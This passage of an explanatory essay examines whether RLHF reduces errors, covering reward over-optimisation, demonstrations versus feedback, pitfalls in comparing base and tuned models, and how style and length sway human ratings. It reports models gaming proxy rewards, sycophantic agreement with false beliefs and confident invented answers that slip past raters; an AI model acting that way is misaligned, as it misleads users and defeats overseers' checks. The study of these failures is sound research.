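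A reward can even favour the truth on average and still increase errors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study why tuned models agree with users' false beliefs, but their result covers any fault that one can label as present or absent. If p is again the starting model's error rate, the change in that rate at the optimum is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\left(m_{wrong} - m_{right}\right)$$

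where $m_{wrong}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's wrong answers and $m_{right}$ is the same average over its right ones. Errors increase exactly when $m_{wrong}$ is larger. Because these are averages of exponentials, a few wrong answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones.

Suppose 40% of the base model's answers are right, and each of these scores one point. Most wrong answers score zero, but one persuasive fallacy, which the base model produces 3% of the time, scores three. Wrong answers average 0.15 points. With a strong penalty for moving away from the base model (β = 2), training raises accuracy from 40% to 48%. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), accuracy drops to 19%, and the fallacy makes up 77% of all answers. The reward is the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty lets training shift the model further towards the highest-scoring answer,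 which is wrong.

Lambert describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues that found this pattern. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters to supply the labels for a second, proxy reward model. As a language model trained against the proxy, its proxy score kept climbing, while its gold score peaked and then fell. With a larger proxy, the gold score fell later and more gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this kind of failure as a reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the model's answers close to the sort on which developers trained the reward model. According to the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, the same kind of failure led OpenAI to release a sycophantic update of GPT-4o in April 2025, after the update had looked good on its training signals.

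### Demonstrations and invented answers

Supervised fine-tuning also brings in outside information, since contractors can write correct answers where the corpus has wrong ones. Anyone arguing for RLHF therefore has to show what feedback offers that demonstrations do not. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) presents an argument that John Schulman made in a talk and adds arguments of his own.

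Goldberg considers two weaker arguments before Schulman's. The first is that demonstrations push a model towards one exact wording, although many wordings may be equally good. Goldberg never found this convincing, because supervised fine-tuning works well in practice. The second argument, from learning theory, is better. A careless or hostile teacher who only shows examples can leave a learner with the wrong rule by leaving out the examples that would show it is wrong. A learner who can propose answers and hear whether they are right is much harder to mislead, if the teacher answers truthfully.

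Schulman's argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from memory, not to summarising a supplied text or writing a story. In his example, as The Decoder reports it, a fine-tuning set includes a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model learned about the film in pretraining, this example teaches it to state what it knows. If it didn't, it may memorise this one answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise, as developers want models to do, and learn to answer confidently when it has no idea. The answer is correct either way, but the contractor who wrote it can't see what the model knows, and so can't avoid asking for answers it doesn't have.

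Conversely, demonstrating "I don't know" for a fact that the model has learned teaches it to withhold that kind of answer. Goldberg and Schulman both expect the same kind of mismatch between answers and knowledge when developers train smaller models on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has learned things that the smaller models have not.

In principle, feedback on the model's own answers avoids the mismatch. A model that guesses will often be wrong and get low scores, so it will learn to guess less. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. If those scores are 1, 0 and −3, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) for answering, which is above zero only if p exceeds 75%. If an error scores −1 instead, the threshold drops to 50%. The developer can therefore choose how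 sure the model should be before it answers, without finding out what it knows. Schulman thinks that models can already estimate, for simple questions at least, whether they know an answer.

Demonstrations are still useful, because reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Goldberg proposes some supervised training on such replies first. Schulman similarly suggests using demonstrations to teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

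One reader of Goldberg's post thought the argument held only if fine-tuning changed only the last few layers. If it changed every layer, the reader argued, the model could learn the new fact as it would in pretraining. Goldberg partly anticipates this by granting that a model may memorise the answers it sees, since the worry is about questions outside the fine-tuning set. Another reader pointed out that, in the InstructGPT paper's results, supervised fine-tuning led to fewer invented facts than RLHF did, and a third replied that this was true only of the largest model. At the very least, such results mean that we can't assume the theoretical advantage of feedback will appear in practice.

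The argument also shows less about reinforcement learning than its conclusion suggests. A developer could question the model, check its answers and write demonstrations of "I don't know" only for the questions it got wrong. Training on those demonstrations would be supervised, and the data would still match what the model knows. Goldberg might count this as reinforcement learning, because he uses the term for any method with an external scoring function. On that definition, checking the model's own answers matters more than the choice of algorithm.

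The benefit of penalising errors then depends on whether the checker notices invented answers. Goldberg states the assumption of a truthful teacher when discussing learning theory, and calls it reasonable there. Schulman's argument depends equally on this assumption, because invented answers have to get bad scores. His own doubts about what raters can check are a reason to question it.

The reweighting formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that, on a question it can't answer correctly, a model outputs an invented answer half the time and "I don't know" the other half. If raters look things up and prefer "I don't know" in 90% of comparisons, then with β at 0.5 the rate of invention falls from 50% to about 1%. If they don't check, and prefer the confident invention in 70% of comparisons, the rate rises to 84%. In the second case, feedback trains the model to make things up, which is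 Goldberg's objection to demonstrations.

Goldberg's scheme also depends on how bad an error is compared with abstaining, but Schulman noted that a ranking only records which answer is better. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a larger reward gap means that raters agree more often on which answer is better, so a trivial slip and a dangerous falsehood get the same penalty if raters reject both equally often. Goldberg's proposal for doing without human feedback would help with unnoticed errors. A person writes a correct answer in advance, and a second model checks whether the first model's answer agrees with it. Raters then don't have to spot falsehoods unaided, although this is closer to a verifiable reward than to a human preference.

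### When judging is easier than producing

A reward model learns about human preferences only from a fixed set of comparisons, and the answers that the language model then writes for it to score contain no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that using a reward model can therefore lose information about those preferences but cannot add any. They prove that if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF gives the same result as training the language model directly on the comparisons with DPO. Yet in practice, online methods, in which the model writes new answers during tuning, usually beat offline methods, which use only the fixed set.

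To find out why, Swamy and colleagues tuned Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They first trained each model on about 117,000 example summaries, then used about 93,000 human comparisons to tune it further in two ways. For the offline version, they ran DPO directly on the comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post. The highest and lowest became a new training pair for DPO. Both versions used the same DPO settings, so only the data differed.

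The online version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. A round of online training also improved a model already trained offline, with no further human data, whereas a second pass over the original comparisons did not close the gap. The advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers used progressively less of the comparison data.

They then tested several explanations. If new samples made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result. If reward models benefited from a wider range of data, the advantage should have disappeared when all the comparisons came from a single model, but it did not. A separate reward model did predict held-out preferences better than one built from a language model's token probabilities, as in DPO. This result did not explain why one kind of model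 learned more than the other from the same data.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network needs fewer examples to learn it. Many problems are like this. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check but may take an hour to solve. Once training has found a simple reward model that fits the comparisons, reinforcement learning only has to search among the language models that score well on it, and can ignore the others that would fit the same data. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

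If this explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish when writing a summary is no harder than judging one, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing one little harder than judging one, and the online version's lead shrank to about one percentage point. They then returned to longer summaries but replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text in the same order. Predicting this score requires knowledge of the reference text, and a model with that knowledge could copy the text out as its summary. Online training brought no improvement, although a second offline pass still raised the score slightly.

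These experiments are careful, but they used small models and a single task, and both tests changed the source of the preferences along with the difficulty of judging. They also compare two forms of preference training. The offline models had already seen rejected summaries, so the results don't measure what negative feedback adds to demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to the comparison with demonstrations and to verifiable rewards, and they predict a larger advantage on tasks that require long-range planning.

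If they are right, penalising errors should help most with work whose faults are easier to find than to avoid, such as a long calculation, a program or a rambling summary. It should help less with recalling an isolated fact. Somebody who doesn't know the name of the Han Solo film can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one without looking it up, and a reward model would have to store the fact itself, much as the ROUGE-L judge has to store the reference text. A reward model could still learn the simpler rule that precise answers to obscure questions are often wrong, which would make a language model more cautious about what it doesn't know without teaching it new facts.

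## How to compare a model before and after tuning

To test such predictions, researchers score a model before and after tuning and subtract one score from the other. The effect of tuning is then

$$\Delta = S(\text{tuned}, p_1, s_1) - S(\text{base}, p_0, s_0)$$

where S is the score on a test, p is the way of prompting, and s covers how the researchers sample and mark the answers. The two models don't have to get the same prompt, and a prompt that suits one may cripple the other. One can compare how both respond to a bare question, or compare each at its best. In the invented example from the first section, that choice turns a gain of 37 points into a loss of three.

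Real differences can be just as large. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with four kinds of prompt, always taking the most probable token. The last column below shows the gain over each baseline for a hypothetical tuned model that scores 75%.

| Prompt | Base model's score | Apparent gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|
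| The question alone | 69.0% | 6.0 points |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 61.6% | 13.4 points |
| Qwen's chat format | 50.6% | 24.4 points |
| The format used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.0% | 75.0 points |

### Getting a base model to answer

A base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini classify each response as an answer or a continuation. When the prompt contained only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt presented the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, even when given only the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had pretrained them on questions joined to their answers. If so, these base models had already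 received some of the training that other developers leave until later, and a before-and-after comparison would not measure its effect.

Chat templates can make it hard to compare a base model with its tuned version. A template is a set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, and a model usually learns what the markers mean in post-training. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format. They gave it plain prompts instead but kept the chat format for the tuned model. They acknowledge that their comparison therefore mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template.

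Identical plain prompts can be unfair to the tuned model. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used them for both base and tuned models, then retested 21 tuned models in their own formats for this reason. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) improves on this by testing both models in both formats. Its main comparison gives each model its native format, and the other two combinations show how much the format contributes. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) ran a similar check when measuring how well Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking of answers. Tuned models did better than their base versions at every size in either format, but the chat format greatly increased the measured margin for two of the tuned models, so the direction of the effect was more trustworthy than its size.

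Worked examples in the prompt show a base model what kind of text should come next. A tuned model needs them less, because it has already learned to answer. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, gives worked examples only to base models, on the grounds that without them, a failure to understand the format could be mistaken for missing knowledge. The tuned versions of all three models still scored substantially higher, although their formatting was only slightly better. This is reasonable evidence that tuning did more than fix the format, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training as completely as *ListQA* suggests, because the prompts also differed. Worked examples also don't always bring out a base model's best performance, as the 61.6% in the table shows.

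### Marking and sampling the answers

An automatic marker has to find the final answer in a response before checking it. If the marker looks for the answer only in a box and the base model writes it in a sentence, the marker counts a correct answer as wrong. Training can then raise the score just by teaching the model to use the box.

In a 2025 blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below its score in official or standardised evaluations. In several, the starting model beat the trained one when the starting model was properly tested. They suggest the causes of the low scores included prompt formats, answer extraction, temperature, limits on answer length and missing worked examples.

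One of the seven papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 28.8 from correct ones. In the table above, dropping the chat format raised the same model's score by 18.4 points without any training. Chandak and colleagues took the baselines and the trained models' scores from different evaluations, and better settings might have raised the trained models' scores too. Their comparison shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but the true gains may not be zero. All seven papers concern reasoning, not human ratings, but the same mistakes can occur in studies of preference training.

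Different sampling settings can also create a gap between the two models' scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions. Suppose the probability that a model assigns to the right answer is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. At temperature 1, the model is right 67% of the time. At temperature 0, it always gives the more probable answer and is right 75% of the time. Someone who tested the base model at temperature 1 and the tuned model at temperature 0 would credit tuning with eight points that came from the change in temperature.

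In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested published models using the same grader and sampling settings for all of them. A small model with a reported score of 46.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition scored 30.9% in the retest. Some other models scored higher than their developers had reported.

A model can also raise its score by guessing more. In a test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that the tuned model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained on reasoning examples left only 76. On the questions both attempted, the two were almost equally accurate, at 17.4% and 17.5%. The second model would have looked better on a simple count of correct answers because it tried more questions. DeepSeek-R1 also left fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3,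 but it was more accurate on the questions both attempted, at 34.6% against 27.5%.

### Practice on similar tasks

Training data may contain tasks that resemble the test, even if it contains none of the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. Fine-tuning only the older models recreated a similar gap, so the original gap probably came from practice.

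Post-training data can give a tuned model practice on the kind of task a test uses, which its base model may not have had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before testing them. This takes a lot of compute, and in a study of preference training it might also overwrite some of what the model learned from the preference data. If the gap between the tuned and base models then vanished, we could conclude that practice can replace the tuning on that test, but not that the tuning had no effect.

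Memorised test questions are a related problem. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each mathematics problem and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct final answer for 58% of the problems in MATH-500 but for none in the newer AIME 2025. A Llama model did so for 2.8% of MATH-500. Since a tuned Qwen model inherits what its base version memorised, a higher MATH-500 score after tuning may partly reflect better recall of old solutions.

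Even a fair comparison of a base model with its published "instruct" version measures the combined effect of every stage of post-training. To isolate the effect of human feedback, researchers also need a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before the preference stage.

### The case against testing base models for reasoning

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that better prompts alone don't solve the problem. They say that pretraining rewards a model for likely text, so correct reasoning in a base model's output is incidental. They compare testing a base model for reasoning with testing whether a tumour classifier can identify patients' gender. If the classifier identified gender less accurately in older patients, a model built to recognise gender wouldn't necessarily share this bias.

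In their view, better pretraining data would not remove the mismatch, because even good textbooks include wrong answers to explain why they are wrong. A base model might follow "Answer:" with "C" and then explain why C is a mistake. An automatic grader that checks only the letter would wrongly count this as a reasoning failure.

Chan and colleagues also tested 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on two kinds of prompt, with 7,600 prompts of each kind. The first kind gives statements such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", from which it follows that Sam made dinner. In the second kind, the second statement is "Sam made dinner", from which it does not follow that Ann had lunch. Most of the models usually completed both kinds in the same way, by naming the person missing from the second statement and copying the words that had followed that name earlier.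 The researchers conclude that the models were following a word pattern that happens to give a valid conclusion in one case and a fallacy in the other.

Limitations found in a base model may not carry over to its tuned version. When a model's scores rise after post-training, it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from better reasoning and how much from following the instruction to give a correct answer.

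Chan and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that pretraining data often includes instructions with correct answers. They reply that the data doesn't deliberately leave out wrong answers. The second is that researchers can steer a base model into following instructions. They accept this as a way to control the confound, but say researchers must show that the steering succeeded. They note that worked examples may only teach a model to copy a format or the mix of answers. The third is that a base model's scores help predict its scores after post-training. They agree, but say this still doesn't separate better reasoning from better instruction-following.

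Calling correct reasoning "incidental" seems too strong. When the correct answer is the most likely continuation, working it out lowers the training loss. The experiment also included no tuned models, so it can't show that tuning stops models from committing the fallacy. But the confound is real, and it matters here because a model may answer more consistently without reasoning any better. Chan and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on tuned models, but measuring what tuning added requires testing the base model too. Because they accept steering, their advice still allows such tests with proper controls.

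### Comparing a model with its corpus

The claim that RLHF makes a model better than its training data is even harder to test, because researchers almost never measure the average quality of a corpus. Most of the people who wrote it are unknown, and few of them have ever answered the questions in a benchmark. Comparisons with people usually use another group's scores, such as those of the exam candidates in OpenAI's results for GPT-4, who may know more or less than the people who wrote the corpus.

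Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compare models with a known population in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. They used ten datasets about the United States, on subjects such as health, work and crime, and asked models questions such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana. The models' answers generally matched the real proportions poorly. But the benchmark measures what a model knows about a population, and the people in that population may not have written the model's training text. It also scores a model on how closely it matches people, not on whether it outdoes them.

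A direct test would need text by known authors, an independent measure of their skill and an objective way to score the model on the same task. Chess offers all of these, which is why Zhang and colleagues could show that a model outplayed the people in its data. Their models were not tuned on human feedback, but players as weak as those in the data could choose between pairs of the model's moves. Researchers could then tune the model on these choices and rate it again at the same temperature. A further rise in its rating would be evidence that ordinary human judgement can improve a model beyond what it learns by imitation.

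### How small an effect a test can detect

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that could have been in it. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A score of 74% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If we treat the two models' scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends nearly 4 points either way, so a real gain of one point is too small to detect reliably.

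Pairing the answers by question makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the base model gets 740 of the 1,000 questions right and the tuned model gets 750. If tuning corrected 40 answers and spoiled 30, only those 70 changes add noise to the difference. The standard error is about √70/1000, or 0.84 points, which is less than half the unpaired figure, but the one-point gain could still be due to chance. If tuning instead corrected 15 answers and spoiled 5, the standard error would be 0.45 points, and the same gain would be more than twice the standard error. Pairing should work well for a model before and after tuning, since both versions tend to find the same questions hard. It requires the result for each question, which a table of average scores doesn't contain.

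In Miller's example of a paired test, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 questions. By the same formula, a 1-point difference takes about 8,700. Extra questions help less when they are related. DROP, the reading-comprehension test on which InstructGPT's score fell, has 9,622 questions in Miller's example but only 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error. Sampling several answers to each question can help on a small test. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

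Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. These standard errors also reflect only how the questions were chosen and the answers sampled. Repeating the preference training with other raters or another random seed would produce a somewhat different model, so a result from one training run may not hold for the method in general.

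### The cleanest design

The cleanest experiment starts from one checkpoint that has finished supervised fine-tuning. Researchers keep one copy unchanged and train another on preferences. The difference between the two copies is the effect of preference training. Researchers could also train a third copy for the same number of steps, using only the answers that raters preferred as further demonstrations. Comparing it with the preference-trained copy would help show whether marking some answers as worse adds anything to showing the model more good ones, as the argument about penalising errors claims. The training should be repeated with several random seeds.

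Researchers should then test every copy on the same questions in both plain and chat formats, with and without worked examples. If they pick the best prompt for each copy, they should do so on separate questions, because choosing prompts on the test questions will inflate the scores. Temperature, answer length and number of attempts should be the same for every copy, and a person should check a sample of the answers that the automatic marker rejects. Testing the original base model in the same way would show how much of the total gain came before the preference stage. Tu and colleagues also ask for at least one set of test questions that shows no sign of memorisation. They wrote their standard for verifiable rewards but say it can also be used for RLHF.

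The results should include accuracy on all questions, accuracy on those that every version of the model attempted, the share left unanswered, and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Human ratings should accompany these scores but not replace them. Truthfulness and reading comprehension need separate scores. InstructGPT's tuning improved the first and harmed the second, and an average could have hidden both changes.

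## Human ratings, and how much of them is style

Much of the best-known evidence for RLHF comes from showing people two answers and asking which is better. Models trained with RLHF do very well on this test, partly because it measures what the training optimises. A model can win more comparisons by making fewer mistakes or by presenting the same mistakes more attractively, and the votes don't show which it did.

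### Summaries that beat their own training data

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, came close to directly testing whether human feedback can make a model's writing better than the text it imitates. They collected 123,169 Reddit posts that included the writer's own summary of 24 to 48 tokens, and fine-tuned models built like GPT-3 to imitate these summaries. They then trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries and tuned the models against it with PPO. Raters compared each model's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

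Raters preferred the summaries of a large supervised model, trained only by imitation, to the human ones just 43% of the time. After training on human feedback, a model a tenth of that size, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the human summaries 61% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion parameters did so roughly 70% of the time. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the human ones.

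The tuned models learned to write longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explains about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised one. After an adjustment for length, raters still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time.

A change in temperature can't explain the result, because Stiennon and colleagues sampled from every model at temperature zero. They also found evidence that the reward model contained information about people's preferences that the supervised model lacked. On pairs of summaries from the feedback models, the reward model predicted 62% of people's choices, while the supervised model's own probabilities did no better than chance. Training that only sharpened those probabilities would not have had this information.

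The human summaries may have been easy to beat, however. Reddit users wrote them for people skimming a thread, while the raters judged how well a summary could stand in for the whole post. On a set of news articles, the same raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. T5, a model trained only by imitation, also beat the news references when sampled at low temperature. So a model doesn't always need human feedback to beat the reference text, although on Reddit it apparently did.

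The experiment also did not compare feedback with better demonstrations. Contractors spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have them spend as long writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Some of the advantage may have come from careful human effort of any kind rather than from marking bad summaries as bad.

The gain carried over to news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, tuned only on Reddit posts, summarised them almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, and in about half as many tokens. Summaries suit this kind of training because anyone who has read the post can check whether the summary is faithful to it.

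### What the InstructGPT votes measured

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT by applying the same method to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. They tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Raters preferred its answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 percentage points), and to those of GPT-3 with a prompt of worked examples 71% of the time (±4 points).

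Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 85% corresponds to a lead of 1.73 points and one of 71% to a lead of 0.90, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap, or slightly less, without any training. This suggests that GPT-3, when prompted well, could already do nearly half of what raters liked about InstructGPT. Two researchers each spent an hour trying out prompts on GPT-3, and the prompt with the highest reward model score was chosen. A longer search might have closed more of the gap.

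That estimate is crude because the votes don't fit a single scale. InstructGPT beat its own supervised version 73% of the time, slightly more often than it beat prompted GPT-3, even though the supervised version was generally better than prompted GPT-3. Preference training mattered a good deal by the 73% figure, which comes closest to isolating its effect because the supervised version had already learned from the contractors' demonstrations.

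Raters even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and this held when GPT-3 had the prompt of worked examples. A model with less than a hundredth of the parameters is very unlikely to know more. Raters must have been rewarding something else, such as answering the question asked and keeping to the requested format. (On TruthfulQA this small model did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size.)

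The mix of prompts made this outcome more likely, because many prompts had no single right answer. Requests to generate text made up 46% of the ranking data and brainstorming another 11%, while classification and question-answering together made up about 18%.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the contractors who produced its training data. They hired other raters, who had produced none of that data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors did. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a few individuals, but people in general may share a taste for certain kinds of answer.

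### Length

Stiennon and colleagues asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, which limited how much a model could gain by writing more. Chatbots can usually write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama-7B on three sets of preferences to find out how much of the improvement came from length. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, the StackExchange set uses readers' upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains automatically generated comparisons of assistant replies.

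They sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. An improvement unrelated to length should appear within the bands. They then ran PPO again with a reward that depended only on length,

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{n(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where n(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length. This reward is highest when the answer is exactly L tokens long, whatever it contains. As a further comparison, they drew eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. The last three columns give each method's win rate against the supervised model.

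| Preference data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| StackExchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward with no information about content therefore did about as well as one learned from preferences. But length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary PPO model, and it still beat the longer answers chosen from eight samples. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the model has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

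The judges in this experiment were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may be biased towards length. The learned rewards were also weak. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the answer people preferred 61.5% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time. A better reward model might have beaten the length formula by a wider margin.

One of their attempted fixes supports this. They removed StackExchange comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then trained a new reward model on the rest. The resulting language model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and the simulated judges preferred it to the ordinary PPO model 57% of the time. A model can therefore learn something besides length from preferences, but the same fix made results worse on RLCD and did not yield a usable model on WebGPT.

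### Leaderboards that adjust for style

Similar questions arise on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. The research group LMSYS then adjusted this ranking for the length and formatting of the answers. In its simplest form, such an adjustment adds a term for style to the formula:

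$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\left(s_a - s_b + \gamma\,(z_a - z_b)\right)$$

Here s is a model's strength, z measures a feature of its answer, such as length, and γ is that feature's effect on votes, estimated from all the comparisons together. Suppose a model beats a rival 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 points, and its longer answers account for 0.3 points of that lead. If both models' answers were the same length, its lead would be 0.11 points and it would win only about 53% of the time.

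LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the adjustment changed the ranking and that style strongly affects a model's position. LMSYS offered this as an explanation for why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added emojis and emotional tone to the adjustment because newer models on the site seemed more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

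Changes of a place or two near the top mean little, with or without these corrections, and the estimated win rates are more informative than the ranks. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing a very small fraction of the votes, chosen for their effect on the order, could reorder the best models on Chatbot Arena.

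Adjusting for style can also correct too much. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, notes that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Length may as well. If a model writes more because it covers more of what the user asked, adjusting for length removes credit for a better answer. Leaderboards also compare different companies' models rather than one model before and after tuning, so they are only indirect evidence of what preference training adds.

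### Lambert's defence of style

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert argues that critics are wrong to treat style as superficial. People buy books that retell familiar material because how it is told matters, and Lambert thinks the form of an answer is closely tied to the information in it. He notes that the Llama 3 Instruct models did extremely well on Arena, which people generally credited to their succinct, clever style. Lambert would consider RLHF valuable even if it only made models more fun to use.

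Lambert illustrates the change with two versions of Tülu 3 70B, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one with preference training added. When asked what RLHF is, the first wrote four paragraphs of prose. The second gave similar information at greater length, with headings and numbered lists. Lambert says the answer grew longer because training fits the model to the average preference, and many users find a fuller answer more thorough or trustworthy when they judge it quickly.

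Lambert defends only some gains in ratings. He describes papers from 2023 and 2024 whose small models beat GPT-4 on automatic chat tests but never became popular, because they did not perform as well in ordinary use. Some of these tests now correct for answer length. The developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models reported that DPO raised human preference while lowering benchmark scores. Lambert's example of a good trade-off is Starling Beta, a small model from 2024 that rose ten places on Arena after preference training. Its answers grew longer, but in a way he thinks helped readers.

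Lambert is right that a clear answer is more useful to its reader than a muddled one with the same content, so a preference for style is often a preference for quality. This is a reason to think RLHF is useful, but it doesn't show that RLHF reduces errors. That depends partly on whether an attractive style makes errors easier or harder to notice.

### Confident errors

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 and another to mark specific faults in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. The researchers suspected that raters rely on what is easy to see because checking facts takes effort.

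They then instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively, hid these instructions from the raters, and again asked crowdworkers to look for errors, telling them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
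|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven of the errors in the assertive answers, compared with more than half of those in the cautious ones. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of fault, or about 60 for each style of answer, so the exact rates are uncertain. They also knew what they were looking for, but the difference between the two groups is still large enough to take seriously.

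Ratings of assertiveness and of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Training on such ratings could therefore make a model more assertive, and so make its errors harder for the next round of raters to find. Hosking and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that RLHF was the cause. As remedies, Hosking and colleagues suggest trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or several raters for each answer.

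### When the reward stops tracking quality

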